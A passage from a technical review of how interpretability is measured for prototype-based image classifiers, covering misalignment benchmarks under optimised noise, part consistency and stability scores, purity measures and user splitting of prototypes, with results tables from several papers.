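A deletion test checks whether the highlighted pixels matter, but not whether the other pixels are irrelevant, which a user is also likely to assume on seeing a box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test this second assumption in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They use "spatial misalignment" to mean that a match depends on pixels outside the highlighted region.

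For each test photograph, they take the prototype with the highest score and draw a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. This box is larger than ProtoPNet's usual one, which makes the test more lenient. They then use projected gradient descent to search for the noise outside the box that lowers the prototype's score most. The search takes 40 small steps, each in the direction that reduces the score fastest. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, this noise could not lower it.

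Three measures compare the results before and after the attack. In the formulas, b and b′ are the boxes before and after, g and g′ are the prototype's scores, and r and r′ are the numbers of prototypes from other classes that outscore it. The benchmark averages each measure over all the test photographs.

- Location change = 1 − (area shared by b and b′ / total area covered by b and b′)
- Activation change = (g − g′) / g
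- Rank change = r′ − r

Suppose the cardinal's crest prototype scores 2.40 in a photograph and has a box of 70 by 70 pixels. After the attack, the box has moved 14 pixels to the right and the score has dropped to 1.80. The two boxes share 56 × 70 = 3,920 pixels and together cover 5,880, so the location change is 1 − 3,920/5,880, or 33%. The activation change is 0.60/2.40, or 25%. If two jay prototypes score above the crest after the attack and none did before, the rank change is 2. All three changes would be zero in a perfectly aligned model.

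Sacha and colleagues trained four models on CUB with the same type of network, ResNet34, and averaged three training runs for each:

| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |

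None of the models highlights exactly the region it used. In ProtoPNet, adding noise only outside the box lowers the strongest match score by almost a quarter on average. On photographs of cars, ProtoPNet's activation change was 28.4% and its location change was 35.3%.

TesNet did best on all three measures. Removing the training terms that keep its prototypes distinct and its classes apart left the results much the same, and activation change even fell to 1.6%. Sacha and colleagues therefore suspect that TesNet's advantage comes from its similarity function, which uses the dot product instead of distance.

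### Training a model to ignore the rest of the image

The same paper proposes a remedy in which the network processes each training image twice, the second time with everything outside the top 10% of one prototype's similarity map masked. An alignment loss penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The extra pass lengthens training by about 40%. A simpler addition, masking augmentation, covers up to six random rectangles in half of the training images with noise or grey.

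For ProtoPNet, the two methods together cut activation change from 23.7% to 1.7%, location change from 24.0% to 8.5% and rank change from 13.5 to 1.6. Accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at 76.5%. TesNet needed only the masking, which reduced its activation change to 0.1% and raised its accuracy by one point.

The remedy worked less well for ProtoTree and ProtoPool. ProtoTree's activation change fell to 1.7%, but its box still moved by 20.7%, and giving the alignment loss a much larger weight lowered its accuracy to 72.4%. ProtoPool hardly improved, with an activation change of 8.4% and a location change of 30.0%. Sacha and colleagues suggest that ProtoPool's similarity function, which subtracts the map's average from its maximum, already produces well-focused matches. That explanation is hard to reconcile with ProtoPool's location change, which was the largest of the four models both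 before and after the extra training.

### Misalignment or sensitivity to noise?

Carefully optimised noise can disrupt most neural networks, so a high score on this benchmark might reflect a general sensitivity to such noise rather than a misplaced box. Any activation change above zero proves that pixels outside the box can affect the match, but the size of the change depends both on how much of the evidence lies outside the box and on how strongly the network reacts to this kind of noise. The benchmark doesn't include equally strong optimised noise inside the box or ordinary changes, such as placing the same bird in front of a different background, either of which would help separate the two factors.

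Some of its results suggest that activation change measures more than general fragility. When Sacha and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with the alignment loss but no masking, the attacked match became much more stable, with activation change falling from 23.7% to 2.9%. The labels remained almost as easy to disrupt, as the attack still lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, compared with 8.2 before. Similarly, replacing ResNet34 with VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, lowered activation change to 7.0%, although accuracy still fell by about six points under attack. This is consistent with receptive fields causing much of the problem, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

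The effect of masking augmentation is harder to interpret. A network trained on images with noisy and grey patches could score better because it has learned to match smaller parts, or only because it has become better at ignoring noise.

Activation change and rank change are also hard to compare between models. Activation change depends on the similarity formula. If an attack doubles a match's squared distance from 0.1 to 0.2, ProtoPNet's score falls by 25%, but ProtoTree's falls by only 10%. The difference between their results, 23.7% and 6.5%, could therefore be largely due to their formulas. Rank change avoids this problem because it compares scores within one model, but it depends on how many prototypes the model has. A drop of 13 places is much smaller, in relative terms, among ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes than among ProtoTree's 200.

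Location change has a different weakness, since noise can shift the box even if the original match is as strong as before. The software redraws the box from the entire similarity map, and noise can raise the values of cells over the altered pixels. For example, TesNet with masking had an activation change of 0.1% but a location change of 9.0%. These weaknesses make the measures more useful for comparing two versions of the same model than for comparing two different designs.

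### Networks with smaller receptive fields

Carmichael and colleagues take a stricter approach than training a network to disregard distant pixels. In their model, PixPNet, those pixels cannot affect the prototype at all, because the model takes its features from an intermediate layer of a standard network, where receptive fields are still small.

They also replace the enlargement with an algorithm that works out exactly which pixels can affect each grid position. The highlighted region is the receptive field of the best match, so it is guaranteed to contain every pixel that contributed to the match. To draw a full heat map, the software gives each pixel the highest similarity score among the grid positions it can affect.

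Smaller receptive fields reduce accuracy. The table gives results for uncropped CUB photographs. Its last two columns come from a test that starts with random noise and restores the real pixels in order of supposed importance. They show how much of the image had to be restored to recover the original similarity score.

| Network | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, PixPNet's map | Pixels needed, enlarged map |
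|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |
| VGG16 | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG13 | 33.5% | 78.1% | 29.5% | 99.2% |
| VGG16, earlier layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG13, earlier layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG11, earlier layer | 8.3% | 72.9% | 11.2% | 30.5% |

The most accurate PixPNet reached 81.8%, but its average receptive field was 100% of the image. The paper lists this version among the models that localise to parts, yet by the paper's own argument its highlighted region should be the whole photograph. A field of 9.7%, roughly a square of 70 by 70 pixels, could plausibly isolate a bird's head, but accuracy was about six and a half points lower. With a field of 52.5%, accuracy was only two points lower, but the region covered half the image. On photographs of cars, accuracy fell from 86.4% with a field of 70.4% to 80.1% with a field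 of 15.8%.

These accuracies are hard to compare with those of earlier models. Carmichael and colleagues found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its main descendants used accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, which can inflate the reported result. They tuned PixPNet on separate photographs instead. Many of the earlier results also come from cropped images.

In all ten networks tested, PixPNet's map needed fewer pixels to recover the score than the enlarged map did. PRP could be run on only two of these networks. In a ResNet18, it needed 25.4% of the pixels, compared with 96.8% for the enlarged map and 4.1% for PixPNet's map. In a ResNet50, PRP needed all of the pixels and did slightly worse than the enlarged map.

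This is compatible with PRP beating enlargement every time in the deletion test, because the two tests measure different things. A method does well on the deletion test if it finds a few pixels whose loss ruins the match, whereas the restoration test requires it to find enough pixels to rebuild the match. PixPNet's map has a built-in advantage in the restoration test, because restoring the whole receptive field of the best match always restores its score.

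PixPNet's region rules out every pixel outside it, but does not show which pixels inside it mattered. If the region in the horse photograph contained both the grass and the watermark, the user still would not know which the model had used. PRP could separate the two, but it gives an estimate that has to be checked for each type of network, and Carmichael and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify such estimates within a receptive field. In the 2024 version of their paper, they also made a more modest claim for their own model, changing "object parts" to "image parts" in most of the text. A small receptive field guarantees that a prototype matches a small area, but that area need not correspond to a wing or a beak.

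### Recent scores

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) still uses the misalignment benchmark, applying it to a model that adds a prototype layer on top of an already trained network without changing that network. The model first learns a codebook, a fixed collection of typical feature vectors, without using class labels. It then compares every position in a new image with the codebook entries, keeps the highest score for each entry and adds these scores up with non-negative weights.

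The paper runs the benchmark on ProtoQuant with one convolutional network and one vision transformer, in which every image patch exchanges information with every other patch. ProtoViT and InfoDisent are other recent prototype models.

| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, convolutional | 11.7% | 6.8% | 0.34 | 87.9% → 86.2% |
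| ProtoQuant, transformer | 20.3% | 0.07% | 0.23 | 85.2% → 84.9% |
| ProtoViT, transformer | 21.7% | 2.9% | 1.28 | 85.4% → 82.8% |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.4% | 0.1% | 13.66 | 83.7% → 67.2% |

Janusz and colleagues conclude that ProtoQuant matches or beats the other models on every measure. Its labels are certainly hard to disturb, but they compare it with the standard versions of the four older models, not the versions that Sacha and colleagues had trained for alignment. TesNet with masking has a location change of 9.0% and an activation change of 0.1%, both better than the convolutional ProtoQuant's, and its rank change of 0.4 is almost the same. The older models also used an older network, so some of ProtoQuant's advantage may come from its network rather than its prototypes. The ProtoTree row in the comparison is mostly a copy of ProtoPNet's, so it lists an activation change of 23.7%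 instead of the 6.5% that Sacha and colleagues measured.

In a transformer, every patch can influence every other, so the architecture doesn't confine a match to its box. Yet ProtoQuant's activation change is far lower with the transformer than with the convolutional network, which Janusz and colleagues attribute to the stability of the transformer's global attention. If they are right, a model can draw on the whole image and still do well on the benchmark's test of spatial alignment, as long as background noise doesn't disrupt the match.

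ProtoQuant's use of softmax may also help. Softmax turns the similarities at each position into shares that add up to one, and a share close to one barely changes when the similarities shift. If one entry leads its only rival by 8 before softmax and an attack cuts the lead to 6, its share falls by 0.2%. The prediction can change even when the match is stable. In InfoDisent, the attacked prototype keeps its score and location, but nearly 14 prototypes from other classes overtake it and accuracy drops by more than 16 points.

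PixPNet would be a useful control for the benchmark, but neither paper tested it. If its box covered the full receptive field of the best match, noise outside the box could not lower the score, so any drop would mean the test had an error.

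## Does a prototype stand for the same thing in every image?

Even a well-placed region shows only where a prototype matched in one photograph. A user who learns that a prototype in the invented cardinal-and-jay model stands for "crest" will expect it to stand for "crest" in the next photograph, and will be misled if it has matched the tail. ProtoPNet's training doesn't prevent this, because the network learns only from species labels.

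For several years, researchers illustrated their prototypes with a few chosen examples. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with two scores calculated from CUB's part annotations. The consistency score measures how consistently a prototype matches the same part in different images, and the stability score measures how reliably it keeps matching the same part after slight noise is added.

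### How the two scores work

Both scores depend on which body parts a match covers. The software enlarges the prototype's similarity map to the size of the photograph, finds the highest point and centres a box of 72 by 72 pixels on it. The box covers about 10% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. The software then lists a 1 or a 0 for each of the 15 annotated parts, with a 1 if the part's marked point lies inside the box.

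To calculate consistency, Huang and colleagues collect these lists for all the test photographs of the prototype's own class. For each part, they calculate:

share = photographs with the part inside the box / photographs in which the part is visible

A prototype passes if its largest share is at least 0.8, and the model's consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that pass.

Suppose the cardinal has two prototypes and ten test photographs, each showing every part of the bird. The first prototype's box contains the crown in eight photographs, the beak in six and the tail in two. Its largest share is 0.8, so it passes as a crown prototype. The second prototype's box contains the tail in seven photographs and the belly in the other three. Its largest share is 0.7, so it fails. One of the two prototypes passes, so the consistency score is 50%.

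The visibility rule can change this result. If leaves had hidden the tail in two of the three photographs where the second prototype landed on the belly, its share would be 7/8, or 0.875, and it would pass. Huang and colleagues introduced the rule because a prototype can't match a part the photograph doesn't show, but the rule also leaves out what the prototype matched instead.

To measure stability, the software adds random noise to each photograph and makes a new list of parts. The match counts as stable only if the new list is identical to the old one. If the lists are identical in six of the ten photographs for the first prototype and five for the second, the stability score is the average of 60% and 50%, or 55%. Individual prototypes don't have to meet a threshold.

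A match can be stable without covering any part of the bird. If the box lands on empty sky both before and after the noise, both lists contain only zeros, so they agree. A prototype that always matched the sky would be perfectly stable but fail the consistency test, so the two scores need to be read together.

ProtoTree and ProtoPool need different rules because their prototypes don't belong to a single class. Huang and colleagues use the 30 photographs that each ProtoTree prototype matches most strongly, whatever their species. For ProtoPool, they use the class to which the prototype is most strongly assigned.

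### The benchmark

Huang and colleagues trained five existing designs and one of their own on CUB, using five convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the lowest and highest result for each design.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% | 78.0–80.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% | 78.4–82.0% |
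| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4% | 53.5–64.7% | 77.9–83.3% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% | 81.4–84.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% | 82.5–86.5% |

With a ResNet34 network, only about 300 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes pass the test. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of its prototypes are not interpretable and that hand-picked examples are unreliable evidence. The second conclusion is easier to accept, because an author could fill a paper with convincing pictures from those 300 even though most prototypes fail. The first depends on whether failing the test makes a prototype meaningless to a person.

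ProtoTree may also score low because the benchmark's boxes are misplaced. The benchmark centres its box on the peak of an enlarged map, and deletion tests by Xu-Darme and colleagues showed that ProtoTree's enlarged maps often point to the wrong place. Some prototypes could therefore respond consistently to one part while the box lands somewhere else. Recalculating the scores with PRP would show how many prototypes this affects.

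Huang and colleagues raised consistency in three steps. In the first, they replaced ProtoPNet's distance measure with the dot product used in TesNet, penalized prototypes that resemble others of the same class, and changed a few training settings. These changes alone raised consistency on ResNet34 from 15.1% to 52.9%. Huang and colleagues did not separate the effects of the changes, but the result fits Sacha and colleagues' suspicion that the dot product explains TesNet's good spatial alignment.

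The second step stops prototypes from affecting the scores of other classes. A prototype of a chipping sparrow's wing normally has to match that wing but not the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow, and this conflict can push it towards some other feature. Removing the conflict increased consistency to 67.5%. It also increased the number of similar prototypes in other classes from about four per prototype to 8.5, as expected if species with similar wings could now each have a wing prototype.

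The last step addresses the loss of spatial detail in the network's deeper layers. Early layers have small receptive fields, so their features correspond closely to places in the image. An extra training term compares how similar each pair of grid positions is in the deep layer and in an early layer, and penalises large differences. This brought consistency to 70.6%.

The new model is also more consistent than ProtoPNet on other data and networks. With three vision transformers, ProtoPNet's consistency on CUB ranged from 12.3% to 27.3%, and the new model's from 48.8% to 58.3%. On PartImageNet, which has photographs of 158 classes and 41 kinds of part, ProtoPNet scored between 10.6% and 27.3% and the new model between 34.5% and 55.3%.

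The stability ranking also holds under other definitions of stability. In one variant, a match counts as stable if the old and new boxes share at least 80% of the area they cover together. Each box is 72 pixels wide, so a match that shifts sideways by more than eight pixels fails. Under this rule, ProtoPNet's stability on ResNet34 falls from 53.8% to 35.1%, while the new model's falls from 72.1% to 70.4%. The new model also ranks first when the random noise is replaced with noise designed to move the match.

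### Later scores

Later papers have kept the benchmark, but their comparisons need care. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, introduce a model that fixes the prototypes in advance, at right angles to one another, and trains the network to align its features with them. They report these scores on CUB:

| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LucidPPN | 71.2% | 66.3% |
| OPAL | 50.5% | 75.9% |
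| PIP-Net | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| ProtoPool | 35.7% | 58.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| ProtoTree | 16.4% | 23.2% |

Carretero and colleagues conclude that OPAL comes second on both consistency and stability, but their comparison leaves out TesNet and the model by Huang and colleagues. The figures for the three oldest models are identical to those Huang and colleagues obtained with ResNet152. On that network, the model by Huang and colleagues reached a consistency of 62.1%, so including it would put OPAL third on consistency, though still second on stability. LucidPPN has a different kind of advantage, because it trains with part outlines from a separate model.

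Prototypes can have high part consistency even if they weren't part of the classifier's original training. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) extracts prototypes from a classifier trained in the ordinary way. On four networks, their consistency was 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than that of the earlier models in the paper's comparison.

### Does consistency make a classifier more accurate?

Huang and colleagues found that, among designs built on the same network, the more accurate ones generally had higher consistency and stability. Within ProtoPNet, species with a larger share of consistent prototypes were also easier to classify, and consistency rose as training progressed. They attribute this to the way part-prototype networks classify images, which is by comparing parts. If a prototype taken from a head matches a stomach in the test photograph, the label is likely to be wrong. They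 conclude that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict.

Their own results include several accurate models with inconsistent prototypes, which should be rare if this explanation were right. ProtoTree had a consistency of 16.4% and an accuracy of 71.2% with a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet. With a ResNet50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plants and animals, its accuracy rose to 82.2% but its consistency was still 16.4%. The second network had learned features better suited to birds.

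Combining five of these trees raised accuracy to 87.2%, with consistency at 16.8%. A single copy of the new model on the same network was almost as accurate, at 87.1%, and had a consistency of 56.9%. This shows that a highly accurate classifier can consist mostly of prototypes that fail the test. Combining models usually improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel out, so the comparison doesn't show that consistency is useless to a single tree.

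The link between accuracy and consistency also disappears when the design stays the same and the network changes. On CUB, the two ProtoPNet versions with the highest consistency scores, 31.6% and 28.3%, are the two least accurate. On PartImageNet, the most accurate of the five versions has the lowest consistency score, 10.6%.

Carmichael and colleagues provide further counterexamples with PixPNet, the model with restricted receptive fields:

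| Network | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% | 56.4% | 64.7% |
| VGG19 | 70.4% | 80.1% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
| VGG16 | 52.5% | 79.8% | 69.5% | 51.6% |
| VGG13, earlier layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

The two less accurate versions are more consistent, but stability falls as accuracy falls. A single "interpretability" score combining consistency and stability would hide this difference.

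Changing one component of a model is a better test of cause and effect. When Huang and colleagues increased the weight of the training term that preserves spatial detail, consistency on a DenseNet121 rose from 67.1% to 70.5%, but accuracy fell from 85.4% to 84.8%. They suggest that too much weight on this term interferes with learning the labels. When Carretero and colleagues removed OPAL's competition between prototypes for each image position and its rule that keeps only the best match, consistency fell by 10.2 points and stability by 10.8, but accuracy by only 0.6.

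These results suggest that part consistency and accuracy often share causes, such as better features or longer training. Species that are easy to classify may also be easy to match consistently, perhaps because they have unusual heads or because photographers usually catch them in the same pose. But a mixed prototype, such as the one for "sun or dog", can also separate the classes.

### Purity

Nauta and colleagues introduced a simpler measure, purity, with PIP-Net. It is the share of a prototype's strongest matches that show the same annotated part. For each prototype, they take the ten photographs with the highest similarity scores and cut out a 32-by-32-pixel patch at each match. They count how many patches contain the marked point of each part. If the crown appears in nine patches and the beak in three, the prototype's purity is 0.9. The model's purity is the average over all the prototypes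 it uses.

Purity has no threshold, so a prototype with a share of 0.79 scores almost the same as one with 0.80. In *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta and colleagues say they also treat left and right eyes, legs and wings as the same part, whereas Huang and colleagues count left and right separately.

| Model and network | Purity on test photographs |
|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | 0.14 |
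| ProtoPool, ResNet50 | 0.36 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet50 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

PIP-Net has the highest purity when the methods use the same network, but switching it from ResNet50 to ConvNeXt raises purity by a further 0.28, which is more than the gap between PIP-Net and ProtoPNet. Nauta and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt's first layer, which divides the image into patches, may help. ResNet50 also starts with 2,048 possible prototypes, compared with 768 for ConvNeXt, and its last layers keep less information about location.

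PIP-Net trains in two phases. After the first, which matches altered patches without using class labels, purity was 0.60 with ConvNeXt and 0.29 with ResNet50. Training with class labels then raised it to 0.93 and 0.65. PIP-Net keeps its patch-matching objective in the second phase, so the result shows that labels can improve purity when combined with patch matching. This doesn't contradict Nauta and colleagues, who had blamed the semantic gap on earlier models' reliance on class labels.

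Measuring purity on only the ten strongest matches can overstate it, because a prototype might match crowns in those ten photographs and tails in the next hundred. On PartImageNet, Nauta and colleagues instead counted every patch with a similarity above 0.5, and purity was still 92%. Using ten matches can also understate purity. CUB has few photographs per species, so some prototypes have fewer than ten good matches, and weaker matches make up the rest.

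Photographs of different species can make the test stricter. In *What Do You See in Common?*, Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues (2024) look for features that related species inherited from a common ancestor. Their model, HComP-Net, learns prototypes for each branch of an evolutionary tree, and a prototype is useful only if it shows the same part in every species on its branch. They therefore calculate how often each part appears in the prototype's patches from each species, and keep the lowest share. Suppose the eye appears in 90% of the patches from one species and 40% from another, while the beak appears in 60% from each. The eye scores 0.4 and the beak 0.6, so the prototype's purity is 0.6, the higher of the two.

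By this measure, HComP-Net's prototypes averaged 0.77, compared with 0.14 for an earlier hierarchical model. The 0.77 excludes the 17% of prototypes that HComP-Net flagged as too specific to one species, and including them lowers the average to 0.72. The consistency score doesn't test this property in ProtoPNet, because it uses only photographs of the prototype's own class. A cardinal prototype that matched crowns on cardinals but tails on jays would pass.

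Janusz and colleagues use PIP-Net's definition of purity for ProtoQuant. In *EPIC* (2025), "purity" instead measures how well a network's feature channels are separated from one another, so *EPIC*'s purity values are not comparable with those given here.

### Synthetic birds and pattern purity

Photographs make it hard to say exactly which parts a patch contains. FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse and colleagues created for testing explanations, avoids this problem by using computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 classes is a different combination of parts, drawn from a total of 26 beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with masks that show which pixels belong to each part.

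Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, use these masks to define pattern purity. They take a prototype's ten strongest matches, list the combination of parts in each patch and count the different combinations:

pattern purity = 1 / number of different combinations

One prototype in the experiments matched a red wing together with a leg in some images and a leg alone in others. These are two different combinations of parts, so its pattern purity is 0.5. Under PIP-Net's definition of purity, it would score 1.0 if the leg's marked point fell within every patch. Pattern purity therefore detects a mixture that PIP-Net's purity can miss.

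The score does not account for how often each combination occurs. A prototype that shows a leg in nine patches and a wing in one scores 0.5, the same as one that shows each in five, so a single poor match can halve the score.

### Letting users split a prototype

Michalski and colleagues also let users repair a mixed prototype. Their method, YoursProtoP, starts with a trained PIP-Net and has the user sort a prototype's patches into two groups, such as heads and wings. It then copies the prototype, including its settings and class weights. Further training strengthens one copy's response to heads and the other's to wings, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Because PIP-Net's prototypes compete for each position in the image, strengthening one copy's response at a position weakens the other's. Patches that belong to other prototypes form a third group, to which neither copy should respond.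 A final round of training adjusts the two copies' class weights.

The software finds likely candidates for splitting, so users don't have to search through hundreds of prototypes. It compares the feature vectors of each prototype's patches and looks for groups in which every patch resembles every other. A prototype becomes a candidate if it has two such groups, each with at least two patches. The software ranks the candidates by how different their groups are.

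In the user study, 54 people recruited online worked with photographs of birds, cars or pets, 18 people per category. They saw the ten highest-ranked prototypes, decided which were inconsistent, and labelled the patches of those prototypes. YoursProtoP then split the prototypes while the participants waited, and the participants judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent.

| Photographs | Judged inconsistent | Judged more consistent after the split | Agreement between participants on labels | Average time |
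|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 6 min 9 s |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 9 min 45 s |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 7 min 58 s |

On birds, participants also agreed with the software's grouping 92% of the time. Agreement may have been low on pets because some of the pet prototypes mixed more than two concepts, which a split into two groups cannot separate. Michalski and colleagues suggest splitting such prototypes repeatedly.

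The software had picked out the worst candidates, so the high percentages in the second column don't mean that most PIP-Net prototypes are inconsistent. The judgements after the split are also weaker evidence than they look, because participants were rating the result of their own sorting. Any smaller set of patches might look more uniform than the original ten, and the study didn't include prototypes split at random to test this.

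Purity is a check that doesn't depend on participants' opinions. When the software split ten bird prototypes using its own groups, their average purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The improvement is modest and applies only to those ten prototypes, but Michalski and colleagues list both purity figures alongside averages for entire models. This makes the original PIP-Net's purity appear lower than the 0.92 that Nauta and colleagues had reported for training photographs.

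On FunnyBirds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, and most of the gain in pattern purity came from the first few splits. Accuracy on CUB was unchanged after ten splits, but the FunnyBirds result suggests it may fall if a user tries to repair the whole model.

### Objections to part-based scores

All of these measures except participants' own judgements need part annotations, which few datasets have. Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL's accuracy on five datasets, covering birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers, but could calculate consistency and stability only for the birds. PartImageNet allows the test to be run on other objects. A study like the one by Michalski and colleagues can use people's judgements instead of annotations, but researchers must recruit participants for every new model.

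Where annotations exist, the size of the box affects the result. Seven of CUB's 15 parts are on or around the head: the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and two eyes. A box of 72 by 72 pixels can hold several of them, and a prototype passes if any single part is in the box in 80% of the photographs. A prototype could drift from the beak to the nape and still pass because an eye stayed inside the box. The tail has no such cluster of parts, so a prototype that drifts there is more likely to fail. The cluster also makes stability harder to achieve, because the full list of parts in the box must stay the same. If noise moves the box slightly and the throat drops out, the match counts as unstable even though it still covers the face.

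The patches used for purity have only a fifth of the area, so they are less likely to contain several parts. But a small patch can miss the point that marks a large part. For example, a patch on the tip of a wing may count as showing no part if the wing's marked point is near its middle.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, object that these tests rely on fixed-size boxes and single points, and consider only a prototype's strongest matches. They therefore adapt the consistency and stability scores to FunnyBirds, where masks show which of five parts a prototype has matched. The masks remove the uncertainty about where a part begins and ends, but a model's prototypes may behave differently on generated birds with clearly separated parts than on photographs.

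Even with exact masks, evaluators also have to decide which pixels belong to the explanation. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) tested ProtoPNet with bounding boxes and with similarity maps, and found that the choice affected FunnyBirds scores for properties of explanations other than part consistency. Part consistency scores also depend on this choice whenever the highlighted region is in the wrong place.

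The threshold of 0.8 also hides how close a prototype came to passing. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species. A prototype that covers the same visible part in 23 of 29 photographs has a share of 0.79 and fails, while one that does so in 24 has a share of 0.83 and passes. The failing prototype counts the same as one whose location varies across the whole bird. A threshold does make the score easy to explain, since "70% of prototypes passed" is clearer than an average share. Publishing the distribution of shares alongside the score would show how many prototypes were close to the threshold.

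The most fundamental objection, which Nauta and colleagues concede, is that a prototype can be meaningful without standing for a part. If a prototype for bright blue matched a jay's wing in one photograph and its tail in another, it would get a low score even though a birdwatcher would understand it immediately.

Huang and colleagues could reply that they are testing the claim that each prototype in a part-prototype network corresponds to a specific object part. If a model's explanation is "this wing looks like that wing", a match that moves to the tail is an error, even if the colour matches. The reply is weaker for PIP-Net, which doesn't require its prototypes to be body parts. A low score for PIP-Net is a reason to look at the patches, but it doesn't prove that the prototype is confusing.

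The opposite error is also possible, because a prototype can match the same part every time and still mix things that look different. Michalski and colleagues show one that combines throats and heads of different colours. The bird prototypes their software selected had an average purity of 0.84, so the same part usually appeared in at least eight of the ten patches. Yet participants called over 90% of prototypes selected this way inconsistent, perhaps because they were sorting by colour or pattern, which CUB's part points don't record.

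Even when a prototype consistently matches a crest, a user may not know whether the match came from the crest's colour, shape or texture. *LucidPPN* (2024) tries to reduce this ambiguity by processing colour separately from a greyscale version of the image, so that the explanation can show how much each contributed. Its prototypes usually stay on the same part, with a consistency of 71.2%, the highest in the comparison by Carretero and colleagues. But Elhadri and colleagues point out that shape and texture remain mixed together, so a user still can't tell which of the two produced the greyscale match.

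## Does the match survive changes a person cannot see?

Part annotations can show that a prototype matches crests in ordinary photographs, but not that the network's similarity scores agree with a person's judgment. Hoffmann and colleagues' condition for interpreting ProtoPNet is that the network scores two patches as similar if and only if a person finds them similar. A person must find two patches similar whenever the network gives them a high score, or the scoring sheet will contain pairings that make no sense to its reader. The network must also give a high score whenever a person finds two patches similar. Otherwise, a user who spots a familiar crest in a new photograph can't expect the crest prototype to match it.

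Hoffmann and colleagues derive the condition from how people explain identifications. "This looks like that" only helps a listener who judges similarity for the same reasons as the speaker. If the network's reasons differ from the user's, the user would have to interpret its feature vectors, which nobody can read directly. This argument is about reasons, but the condition covers only verdicts, so a network and a person could meet it even if one judged by colour and the other by shape. Altering the images can expose this difference by separating properties that normally occur together.

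### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

To test whether patches that look similar to the network also look similar to a person, Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on CUB. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for noise that would move the match somewhere else by maximising this difference:

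average similarity at the new place − average similarity at the old place

The search ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent, a method the misalignment benchmark also uses. It altered only the patches involved in the comparison and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

In the published examples, the noise moved the prototype matches to places that made no sense, yet the networks still classified the species correctly. In one photograph, the head prototype matched the head before the noise and the stomach after it, and the stomach match had the higher score.

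One such example refutes the premise as a universal rule. But Hoffmann and colleagues chose their examples from successful attempts, so the pictures don't show how often noise can make a stomach match as a "head". An appendix gives success rates for a looser test on 200 correctly classified photographs: 99.5% with a ResNet-18 network and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. This test counts a photograph as a success if any of its five strongest prototypes moves to a different position, so a shift from the crest to the neighbouring forehead would count, even if the new score were low. As described, the test also doesn't require the label to stay the same. The rates therefore show that designed noise easily moves matches, but not that it usually produces absurd matches while leaving the label unchanged.

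Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, had found a similar effect in the earlier network by Li and colleagues, which compares whole images with prototypes. In one example, the nearest prototype to a handwritten 2 was another 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the label was still 2. The label can stay the same because the final layer combines the distances to all 15 prototypes. The attack could change pixels by up to 0.3, almost ten times the limit of 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the noise was probably visible. Because the final layer's weights were constant, Zheng and colleagues attributed the weakness to the earlier step that turns an image into distances.

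A network's similarity scores can differ from a person's judgment even without noise. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a ProtoTree explanation of an ordinary bird photograph. The matches in it score between 0.960 and 0.993, although a person might not find the patches alike. Researchers can measure how common such cases are by asking people to rate the matches.

### Training on compressed photographs

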